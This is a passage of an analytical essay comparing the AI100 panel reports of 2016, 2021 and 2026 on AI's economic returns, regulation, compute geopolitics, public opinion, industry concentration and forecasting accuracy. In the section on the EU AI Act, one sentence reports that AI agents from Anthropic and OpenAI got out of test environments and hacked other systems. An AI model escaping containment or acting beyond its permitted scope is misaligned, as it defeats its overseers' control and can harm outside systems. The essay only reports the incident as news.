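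Quartz cites a more famous but much weaker figure from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, that 95% of enterprises had received no return on an estimated $35 billion to $40 billion of investment in AI. *The GenAI Divide* (Aditya Challapally and colleagues, 2025) drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public projects. It reported that 5% of organisations had put a tool built for a particular business task into successful use. But only 20% had trialled one, so about one in four of those that tried a tool succeeded. A 75% failure rate is high, but not unusual for ambitious software projects.

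Profit can also be a misleading measure of whether AI works. If every accounting firm uses AI to prepare tax returns in half the time, competition will probably push prices down. The firms might then earn no more than before, while their customers save money.

The claim that AI has no value to users is the hardest of the three to defend. The AI Index estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers, according to The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs*. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson reached an earlier estimate, in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, and multiplying this by twelve months and about 82 million users gives roughly $97 billion a year. Almost none of that value appears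 in national output, which counts what people pay, because most users have free versions. The estimate depends on how accurately people can guess how much they would miss generative AI.

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues at METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 programming tasks. The 16 developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. They were experts working on large programs they knew well, and the tools have improved a lot since. In other studies covered by the AI Index, AI raised output by 14 to 26% in customer support and software development.

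### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers an explanation for how AI could help people with individual tasks without affecting the whole economy. To get much out of a major new technology, companies first have to redesign their procedures, clean up their data and retrain their staff. This work is an investment, like buying a machine, but official statistics mostly leave it out. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, in a J shape.

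Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce services worth $100,000 a year. For two years, 10 of them stop serving customers and reorganise the company around AI. In the third year they return to their normal work, and everyone is now 15% more productive.

| Year | Employees serving customers | Measured output | Measured output per employee | Output including the reorganisation, valued at cost |
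|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $10.0 million |
| 1 | 90 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $10.0 million |
| 2 | 90 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $10.0 million |
| 3 | 100 | $11.5 million | $115,000 | $11.5 million |

The employees never became less productive, and the actual improvement was 15%, but the statistics show productivity falling by 10% in the first year and rising by 28% in the third. The company gave up $2 million of output and now gains $1.5 million a year, so the reorganisation pays for itself in 16 months.

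If the reorganisation had raised productivity by only 2%, recovering the cost would have taken ten years. If it had achieved nothing, the company would have lost the $2 million. The figures for the first two years would have been identical in all three cases, so anyone can describe a disappointing investment as the low point of a J-curve. This is the main weakness of the J-curve as a defence of AI spending.

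The idea has some historical support. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how American factories first used electricity by replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor, which drove the same belts and shafts. The large gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when factories could put a small motor on each machine and rearrange them to suit the work.

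*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) also provides some direct evidence, using Census data on tens of thousands of manufacturing firms. Firms that adopted AI became less productive at first, by about 1.3 percentage points on average, and older firms struggled most. Early adopters tended to grow faster later. These firms used AI mostly before chatbots, for jobs like inspecting products and predicting breakdowns. The drop in productivity may be shorter for firms that adopt a chatbot that needs no new machinery.

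The next few years of data should help to distinguish delayed productivity gains, as the J-curve predicts, from disappointing ones. If Brynjolfsson is right, productivity should rise fastest in industries that adopted AI early, such as computing and publishing, and companies that reorganised should pull ahead of similar companies that did not. A productivity rise that came only from building data centres would not fit that pattern.

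### Could the returns disappoint?

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known case for small gains in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The calculation multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could do or help with about 20% of tasks, and assumed that companies would find this profitable for 23% of them within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27%, or 14.4% of total costs.

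4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

By this calculation, AI would raise productivity by about 0.66% over a decade. The method is sensible, but the inputs look too low for late 2026. They came from early chatbots and a study of computer vision, but agents can now do many tasks from start to finish. If companies could profitably use AI for half of all tasks, the same calculation would give about 7%. Even that figure would exclude any benefit from new products and scientific discoveries.

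The difference matters a great deal to investors. In a US economy of about $30 trillion, a gain of 0.66% is worth roughly $200 billion a year, less than half of what Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend in 2026. A gain of 7% is worth about $2 trillion. AI companies would capture only part of either sum, though they also sell to the rest of the world.

Lenders have become more nervous. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, pays about 7% interest on most of its debt because reliable customers have already signed contracts for the computing power. But buyers of its ordinary bonds, which fund future data centres, now want 15 to 16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

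*Circular financing*, in which a company invests in its own customers, makes demand for AI harder to judge. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of the biggest users of its chips. Such an investment can be a sound way to help a good customer grow, but chip sales funded by the chipmaker are weak evidence that anyone else wants what the chips produce.

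Nearly 55% of Americans were also very concerned about the financial threat, according to a poll reported by Wilkins (2026) in *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble*. Eight days after the panel's report came out, Minevich (2026) declared the gold rush over in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*. Stock markets had their worst week since March 2020 that same week, led by falls in AI and chip companies, according to the newsletter writers Spencer and Roach (2026) in *Meet Your Overlords*.

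Neither rising share prices nor a crash would show whether AI is useful. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the dot-com boom, but online shopping kept growing. The J-curve could be right even if many investors lose their money, because the benefits may arrive too late to repay the loans, or may go to customers as lower prices. Owners of AI chips have to earn back their costs faster than railway owners did, because a chip may be out of date within a few years, while a railway line can carry trains for a century.

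The answer to SQ11 has *changed in degree*. The 2026 panel's view of the benefits of using AI is almost the same as the previous panel's, and little in the aggregate data contradicts it. But AI's economic significance is no longer "comparatively small", because so much of the stock market and of new investment depends on what people expect AI to earn.

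## How did the answers on governments, the public and industry change?

A few companies do most of the spending in the AI boom and choose what to build and when to release it. Three of the standing questions are about the role everyone else should play. In 2021 the panel found governments busy with AI but slow to pass laws about it (SQ7). It wanted researchers to talk with the public more (SQ6) and worried that too many of them were leaving universities for industry (SQ8). By late 2026 several governments had passed binding laws, which differ from place to place, and few universities or countries could afford to build the most advanced AI.

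### The 2016 case against a general AI law

The 2016 panel's consensus, in AI100's first report, was that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks vary from one use to another. The panel wanted different rules for different industries. At least sixteen US agencies already supervised industries connected with AI, including the Food and Drug Administration, which regulated medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulated drones.

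The 2016 report called pressure for tougher regulation "probably inevitable", and that prediction has held up. It warned that badly informed rules would stifle innovation or drive it abroad, but it supported some regulation, modeled on privacy law. Governments would set a broad legal duty, demand transparency and punish violations, while companies worked out the details themselves.

The panel also wanted governments at every level to hire people who understood AI. Without them, officials might ban something useful or approve something dangerous because its maker said it was safe.

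The case against a general AI law depended on each system doing one job, so that the agency responsible for that job could check it. But the same language model can now give medical advice, write trading software and look for security flaws, and no industry regulator is responsible for the model itself. It also makes sense to test a model for dangerous abilities once, before thousands of businesses build products on it.

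Part of the panel's argument still holds, because a model's developer cannot foresee everything a hospital or bank will do with it. A government that wants to cover both kinds of risk needs rules for models and for their uses.

### From initiatives to binding rules

The 2021 panel counted more than 60 countries that had started national AI initiatives since the 2016 report. Few had passed rules specifically about AI, apart from rules on data. The panel was interested in impact assessments, in which an organisation studies a system's likely effects before using it.

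The number of countries with a formal AI strategy has kept growing, especially among poorer ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). But a strategy may commit a government to very little, so binding rules are a better measure of change.

China was one of the first countries to regulate generative AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer it to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and many have had to pass a security assessment.

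The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024 and takes effect in stages, has separate rules for uses of AI and for models. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

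The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026). If the lawyers are right, the Commission could have little power over a model while it is being tested, when its developer knows least about it.

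The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which it finalised in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Europe therefore gained power over the makers of the largest models while delaying protection for people who are denied a job or a loan by software. The 2021 panel considered those harms the most pressing.

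In the United States, the states have legislated first. The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) describe three laws for companies developing the most advanced models.

| State law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
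| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

The California and New York laws are close to the approach the 2016 panel recommended, since companies write their own safety frameworks and must publish them. The Illinois audits go further, because an outsider will check whether a company has done what it promised.

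Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) compares three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

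### How fragmented is AI governance?

According to Smith's list of takeaways, the 2026 panel concluded that AI governance is "fragmented and increasingly framed in terms of national security", and that states agree little on the direction it should take.

The fragmentation among American state laws is fairly mild. A company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can send much the same report to California well within its 15-day deadline. Companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to run a separate system for each place. This helps explain the worldwide influence of European rules, which Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the "Brussels effect."

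A company cannot satisfy every government by following the strictest rule when governments want different things. Chinese regulators expect a chatbot to avoid criticising the Communist Party, so the same product cannot satisfy both them and a customer who wants an honest answer about Tiananmen Square. The US federal government mainly wants companies and agencies to adopt AI quickly. American governments also disagree with each other. According to Stanford HAI, federal policy moved towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills.

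Plenty of evidence supports the panel's point about national security. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and a few months later the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. In June 2026 President Trump signed two documents on AI within three days, both analysed by Fudan University (2026). The first, an executive order, set up a voluntary scheme for assessing how well the most advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The second, a memorandum, directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

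But the takeaway fits national governments better than the state laws or the EU's AI Act, which exempts military and national security uses altogether.

Treating AI as a security matter has advantages because security agencies have money, legal powers and technical staff, which the 2016 panel thought most of government lacked. But these agencies also tend to work in secret and to judge a policy by whether it puts their country ahead. A government that thinks this way may see its own caution as helping a rival.

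### The geopolitics of compute

The 2026 panel devoted one of its two deep dives to geopolitics. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), a notice for a talk on the report, describes part of that subject as "the geopolitics of compute and data".

Governments can control compute more easily than ideas because only a few companies supply advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and that almost all of it depends on one chip foundry in Taiwan. A blockade or major earthquake there could cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips.

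A supplier that others cannot quickly replace is a *chokepoint*. Since October 2022 the United States has used its control over chip technology to restrict what China can buy. Washington expected Chinese companies to build weaker models if they had less compute.

The gap in quality is nevertheless small. Stanford HAI put the best American model at 1,503 points in 2026 and the best Chinese one at 1,464. These scores come from a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On its scale, a lead of *d* points means that the stronger model should win this share of the votes:

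1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 39 points, the result is about 56%. If the models were equally good, it would be 50%.

This does not show that the restrictions failed, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them. Voters on the site mostly ask everyday questions, so their votes may not reveal a lead in long programming tasks or research. The score also doesn't measure how many customers a company can serve, which a shortage of chips limits.

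Other governments have responded by trying to build *sovereign AI*, meaning AI under their own control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) keeps an index of these projects. It found that 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure such as data centres, up from 62% in the previous six months (CNAS, 2026). They included the first such projects in sub-Saharan Africa, in Ghana and South Africa. Only 5% of new projects were for data.

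A "sovereign" data centre gives a country only limited independence. Its chips usually come from an American company and a Taiwanese factory, and CNAS notes that most government projects to develop models still rely on American technology. But a national data centre lets a government keep its hospital records in the country and run a model that a foreign company cannot switch off. Building data in a local language might add more independence for less money, but few governments are trying it.

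Chatham House (2026) thinks smaller countries may also catch up by spending heavily on AI with both military and civilian uses. It expects more countries to look for chokepoints of their own, which may lead to a world with more AI powers but also more fragmentation and more concern with security. That would support the 2026 panel's finding on governance but weaken its finding on concentration.

### Can rival governments agree?

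Governments have many places to discuss AI, but agreeing is harder. In 2026 the United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for all 193 member states, and China continued to build up its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, as Brookings describes. In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement at the Paris summit in February 2025.

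The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes national defence and does not require countries to apply it to activities that protect their national security, so it covers less as governments treat more uses of AI as security matters.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine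 Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026).

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026) points out that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Such an agreement would extend the one Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

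Neither side can easily check whether the other keeps such a promise, because satellites cannot photograph software as they can missile silos. The incident channel may be more useful. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, because both feared starting a war by mistake, and they did not have to trust each other to benefit from it. The talks suggest that the national-security framing leaves room for narrow agreements, though they fall well short of the consensus the 2026 panel found missing.

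The answer to SQ7 has *changed in degree*. Both panels saw a lot of government activity and no settled approach, but some of that activity now has legal force. The 2021 panel was also more hopeful about international cooperation, and it treated security as one policy concern among many.

### What do people think of AI?

The three panels saw different problems in the relationship between AI and the public. The 2016 panel worried that misunderstanding could turn people against technology that would benefit them. Grosz and Stone recall that it also hoped its report would start conversations about how society might shape and share AI. The 2021 panel thought researchers were doing too much of the talking, and wanted them to go beyond educating people to "participatory engagement and conversation with the public". The 2026 panel complains that AI is changing billions of lives, "yet the public has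 had little say" in how companies develop and use it.

People worldwide have become slightly more positive about AI. In surveys by the polling company Ipsos, the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, although anxiety increased too. Stanford HAI also reports that the share rose by 12 percentage points in Germany between 2022 and 2025, one of the larger increases, and by 10 in France. People in Southeast Asia were among the most optimistic. Ipsos interviews people online, so in countries where many people lack internet access, its samples are richer and more urban than the population.

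In the United States, concern about AI has grown along with its use. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup's "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026) reports that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year. The 2016 panel had expected experience with AI to build trust if the systems worked well.

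Experts are more optimistic about AI than the public. In an earlier Pew survey, 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) describes the same split on nearly every subject in the AI Index. The experts know more about the technology, but they also tend to have secure, well-paid jobs in it. Someone who drives a taxi or answers phones for a living could accept all their technical claims and still expect to lose out.

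In the survey The Next Web describes, Americans also trusted their own government to regulate AI less than respondents in any other country trusted theirs.

### How much say does the public have?

The clearest recent case of the public having a say came in the first week of November 2026, when US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Constantin reports.

The result is too lopsided to dismiss easily, but it probably reflects who bears the burdens of AI more than whether people want it. Opponents of a data centre are more likely than supporters to campaign for a vote, so the places that held one were not typical. The benefits of AI also go to users everywhere, while the noise, new power lines and demand for water stay in one town. A voter who uses a chatbot every day could therefore sensibly vote against a data centre next door.

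They may also reflect a lack of alternatives. Nobody can vote on whether a company should release a more powerful model or whether an insurer should use AI to assess claims, so a planning dispute may be the only way an unhappy citizen can stop anything.

Members of the 2026 panel want people to have more influence than this. In a *Financial Times* article on "handoverism", summarised by Stanford HAI, they argue that deploying AI is a collective choice rather than a technological inevitability, and that society has to stay "in the loop". The phrase recalls *Society-in-the-Loop*, a 2018 proposal by panel member Iyad Rahwan. *Society-in-the-Loop* starts from the idea of a human in the loop, who supervises a machine and corrects its mistakes. That is enough when everyone agrees on what the machine should do. When a system affects people with conflicting interests, Rahwan argued, society first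 has to agree on the trade-offs, such as how much privacy to give up for safety, and then needs a way to check that the system respects them.

If one company holds back, a competitor will go ahead. This is a better reason to make rules that cover every competitor than to have none, and governments have slowed or steered other profitable technologies, including human cloning and supersonic flight over land.

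Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried public input on a small scale by asking about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, as Saffron Huang and colleagues describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The researchers trained one model on the most widely supported rules and another on rules written by Anthropic. The model trained on the public's rules did equally well on language and mathematics tests and showed less social bias. So public input need not make a model worse. But Anthropic chose the topic and the method, and it had no obligation to use the result in its products.

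Sherry Arnstein drew attention to this distinction in her 1969 essay on American city planning, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. The ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Informing and consulting people are the third and fourth rungs, and Arnstein called both tokenism if officials could still ignore what they heard. By that standard, even the conversation the 2021 panel asked for would leave the public in the lower half of the ladder.

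AI100 itself gives the public little say in its reports. Brown University (2021) quotes Stone praising the reports because "AI insiders" write them. Winter mentions a public discussion of the 2026 findings at a museum in Bonn, but it took place nine days after publication, too late to influence them. A future Standing Committee could ask a randomly chosen group of citizens to answer a few of the standing questions alongside the experts.

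The answer to SQ6 did not change. The 2026 panel states the problem more bluntly, but the 2021 panel had already asked for public participation and had written elsewhere in its report that people affected by an AI system should have a say in its design, which they mostly still lacked in 2026.

### Universities fall behind

In its answer to SQ8, the 2021 panel worried about the many researchers leaving universities for full-time jobs in companies. Industry led investment in AI and had a growing presence at research conferences. The panel feared that research would become more applied and that scientists would neglect topics that might hurt business.

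It was right about the trend. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that about 70% of people who completed a doctorate in AI in 2020 went into industry, compared with 21% in 2004. They also found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, the year of the panel's report, by which time the average industrial model was 29 times the size of the average academic one. These figures suggest that the movement of people into industry was only part of the problem.

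Universities can hire a new professor when one leaves, and some professors divide their time between a university and a company, but universities have no similar way to make up for a lack of compute. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported in "Silicon Valley is pricing academics out of AI research" that Stanford's language research group had 68 of the specialised chips used for AI, while Meta was aiming to acquire 350,000, more than 5,000 times as many. This shortage is partly responsible for the brain drain, because researchers who want to study the largest models have to join the companies that have them.

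Universities can do useful work without building the largest models. They can test other people's models, which companies have less reason to do thoroughly. They need access to the models to do this, and the 2016 panel was perceptive to ask governments to remove legal obstacles for outside researchers. One of the laws it named forbids people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted material. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from this law for researchers who study bias in AI, partly because it thought the main obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms.

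Companies have also become more secretive, although the 2021 panel hoped they would share data and platforms with academics who study AI's social effects. Stanford HAI finds that the most capable models are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold their training code and the size of their datasets. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Alexander Wan and colleagues scored companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.

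### A few companies in two countries

The 2026 panel no longer focuses on the contest between universities and industry. It finds that a few American and Chinese actors dominate frontier AI, and that other countries worry about who will own the best systems and who will be able to use them. Rahwan also discusses this concentration of power in the Max Planck Society's *AI has become a major force shaping our world*.

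The figures support the panel. Companies produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, which also found that fewer organisations were building the most advanced ones. The previous year's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The researchers who keep the list judge which models are notable and may overlook some that are well known only in one language, but no plausible correction would bring Europe's count level with that of either country.

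People can have access to a model without owning it, though. Several Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a model, change it and keep using it even if relations with China break down. A university in Nairobi can study such a model in ways that OpenAI would not allow with its best models. The concentration is therefore less dangerous for users than it appears from the figures. Users still depend on the developers, who can decide at any time not to publish the next version.

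Concentration might also help with safety, since a government can inspect five companies more easily than five hundred. The New York law relies on this by applying only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But companies that are hard to replace have more influence over the governments that regulate them, especially if those governments see them as a national advantage.

The answer to SQ8 also *changed in degree*. The 2021 panel already saw industry pulling ahead, but it thought better cooperation could repair the relationship. The 2026 panel describes a frontier that excludes most companies as well as most universities. The 2016 panel came close to this when it noted that AI expertise and data were concentrated in "a small number of large corporations". It raised the point while discussing how to share the wealth from AI, and did not ask who would control the technology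 if only those corporations could build it.

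## Which way did the panels err, and why?

The 2016 panel expected too much of self-driving cars, and the 2021 panel expected too little of language models. The record only partly supports the broader conclusion these errors suggest, that AI experts overrate machines that move and underrate machines that write. Much of what the panels wrote about the future is too vague to count for or against it.

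### What makes a forecast testable?

A testable forecast needs a date, an outcome that anyone can check and a likelihood. Without a date, the forecaster can always ask for more time, and without a checkable outcome, two honest judges can disagree about whether it happened. The likelihood matters because being wrong when 95% sure is a worse mistake than being wrong when 55% sure.

The table applies these requirements to some of the clearest statements in the first two reports.

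| Statement | Date | Checkable outcome? | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| People widely adopt self-driving cars (2016, citing a news article) | 2020 | Yes | None |
| Research on handling objects becomes useful in the home (2016) | 2025 | No, "useful" is undefined | "Perhaps" |
| Radiology does not become fully automated (2016) | About 2031 | Nearly | "Probably" |
| The typical city relies heavily on AI for public safety (2016) | 2030 | No | "Will" |
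| Deep learning loses its dominance (2021) | None | Nearly | "May" |
| AI stays far from human abilities without closer ties to the physical world (2021) | None | No | "Likely" |

None of the six forecasts includes a numerical probability. The radiology forecast comes closest to being testable, because a judge would only have to decide what "fully automated" means and how much certainty "probably" implies.

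People can agree on a word like "probably" and still mean very different odds by it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

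Something similar may have happened in 2021. In the summary of its answer to SQ5, AI100's panel wrote that AI systems "will likely remain very far from human abilities" unless they became more tightly coupled to the physical world. In the full answer the panel wrote "perhaps" instead of "likely", and was talking about common sense and general intelligence. Here is one way to rewrite the sentence so that somebody could score it:

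> There is a 75% chance that, by September 2026, no AI system without a robot body will score 95% or more on HellaSwag.

HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense on which people score about 95%. A probability of 75% is a reasonable reading of "likely", which the UN's climate panel uses for probabilities of at least 66%.

GPT-4 reached 95% in March 2023, so this forecast would have failed. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 75% would have scored 0.75², or about 0.56, and 55% would have scored about 0.30. Both are worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question.

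The panel could fairly object that a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of "human abilities". HellaSwag's questions were also public, so some may have ended up in developers' training data. A better measure would use several tests with new questions, but those take time to write, and the panel already had fourteen questions to answer in its report.

Other forecasters use simpler formats. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), part of an investor's annual review, lists nine forecasts that its authors will grade in a year. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents. This forecast has a date and an outcome that anyone can look up, but it doesn't state a likelihood. Another is that an agent will learn enough from a month of working for customers to fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, without its developer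 improving the underlying model. That will be harder to judge because the companies with the data have an interest in the answer.

Judges can also score looser statements if they decide what would count as failure before looking at what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares both the numbers and the descriptions of the AI landscape in a detailed scenario of AI progress with events. It would be even better to have two outsiders grade each statement separately and to count how often they disagree. They would probably agree about the 2021 panel's remark on deep learning, since it is easy to say what the end of deep learning's dominance would look like, but not about the 2016 panel's promise that AI would enhance education at all levels.

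### The 2026 panel's look back

The 2026 panel partly excuses its predecessors. Smith quotes its takeaway that "few people predicted where AI would be today, even five years ago". According to Stanford HAI's notice for Wooldridge's talk, the mistake was to underestimate how far "scaling the transformer" would go. The error is more surprising because the 2021 panel had identified transformers as a promising route to more general AI.

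In hpd's interview *„KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden“* (2026), panel member Iyad Rahwan says AI progressed faster than expected partly because it did not require the conceptual breakthroughs that progress normally depends on. He says AI researchers used to think that more intelligent machines would need new scientific insights, but found in the scaling era that bigger networks and more data produced new abilities without any change of method.

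Some invented numbers show how much a forecast depends on this assumption. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 believed that fluent, useful language models needed two new ideas, one building on the other, and that each year brought a 20% chance of the next idea. The chance of having both within five years would be only 26%. If one idea were enough, it would be 67%. If no new idea were needed, the forecast would depend on whether companies were willing to buy enough chips.

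Rahwan's account is plausible, though it gives slightly too little weight to new methods, such as training on people's ratings and on problems whose answers a computer could check. But researchers had used forms of both before 2021, which supports the view that developers mostly needed to apply existing ideas on a larger scale.

It is less clear why the panel was surprised. The scaling curves and GPT-3 had both appeared more than a year before its report, so the panel had enough evidence to take further scaling seriously.

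Rahwan also says that the 2021 report was very positive about the potential for rapid progress, but failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment", when AI became a mainstream subject. "Very positive" overstates the optimism of a panel that thought deep learning's dominance might be ending. The ChatGPT moment also differed from the success of scaling, because someone could have predicted the model's abilities almost exactly without foreseeing how many people would want to use it. Programmers outside OpenAI had been using GPT-3 since 2020. ChatGPT offered a somewhat better model through a free chat window in November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million users two months later.

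### Is there a pattern?

Setting the two panels side by side gives a less tidy picture than "too optimistic about robots, too cautious about software".

| Subject | 2016 panel | 2021 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Much too optimistic | About right |
| Robots in the home | Right about narrow uses, too optimistic about handling objects | About right |
| Language | About right | Much too cautious |
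| Code and mathematics | Little to judge | Too cautious, mostly by omission |
| Work, bias and other social effects | Mostly right, often vague | Mostly right, but missed cyberattacks |

Almost all the forecasts that were too optimistic about machines in the physical world came from the 2016 panel. By 2021 experts had seen the car companies miss their targets, and the new panel expected driverless taxis to spread slowly from city to city, as they have. The 2021 panel was too cautious about language, however. The 2016 panel had correctly expected conversation with machines to become steadily more human-like and amateurs to get powerful creative tools.

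The 2021 panel listed mathematical discovery as an unsolved challenge for AI, but it gave no date and did not predict that AI would fail. It also left programming off its list of opportunities. These choices show what the panel thought was important, which is weaker evidence than a wrong forecast.

The pattern also rests on perhaps only two independent mistakes, made by two different groups of people. Large language models drove progress in language, code and mathematics, so a panel that misjudged those models was bound to be wrong about all three. Similarly, driving and household robots both involve coping with untidy surroundings.

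Still, it fits what the roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988), that it was fairly easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. His explanation was that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over far less time. People find walking across a room easy because they are extraordinarily good at it. The 2016 panel recognized the practical difficulty, since it warned about unreliable hardware and expected home robots to do only narrow jobs, but it seems to have treated driving as an exception.

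The panels did better on social effects partly because of the kinds of claims they made. Existing problems usually continue, so it was fairly safe to predict that biased software would keep harming people. Much of the rest was advice, which events cannot refute. Their riskier predictions, such as the 2016 panel's view that AI would replace tasks before whole jobs, mostly held up. But both panels overlooked AI-driven cyberattacks, so they did not reliably spot new social problems.

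### Five possible explanations

A good explanation should account for both the 2016 panel's confidence about cars and the 2021 panel's doubts about language.

The need for consensus does not explain the panels' errors very well. Both panels had to find wording that everyone would accept, and the first one played down outlying views. Suppose three panellists put the chance of some development at 10%, 30% and 80%. Their average, 40%, is a usable forecast. If they have to agree on a sentence instead, they may settle on "could", and a reader learns almost nothing. This explains why so much of the prose is vague, but it should also have made the forecasts about self-driving cars cautious, and they were not.

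The 2026 panel worked in a similar way. Rahwan describes authors collaborating across time zones, with some meeting at a conference in Singapore. They made the most progress at a writing workshop in Oxford early in 2026, which was followed by many rounds of comments, including some from the Standing Committee. Each round can remove mistakes, but also claims that only one author is willing to defend.

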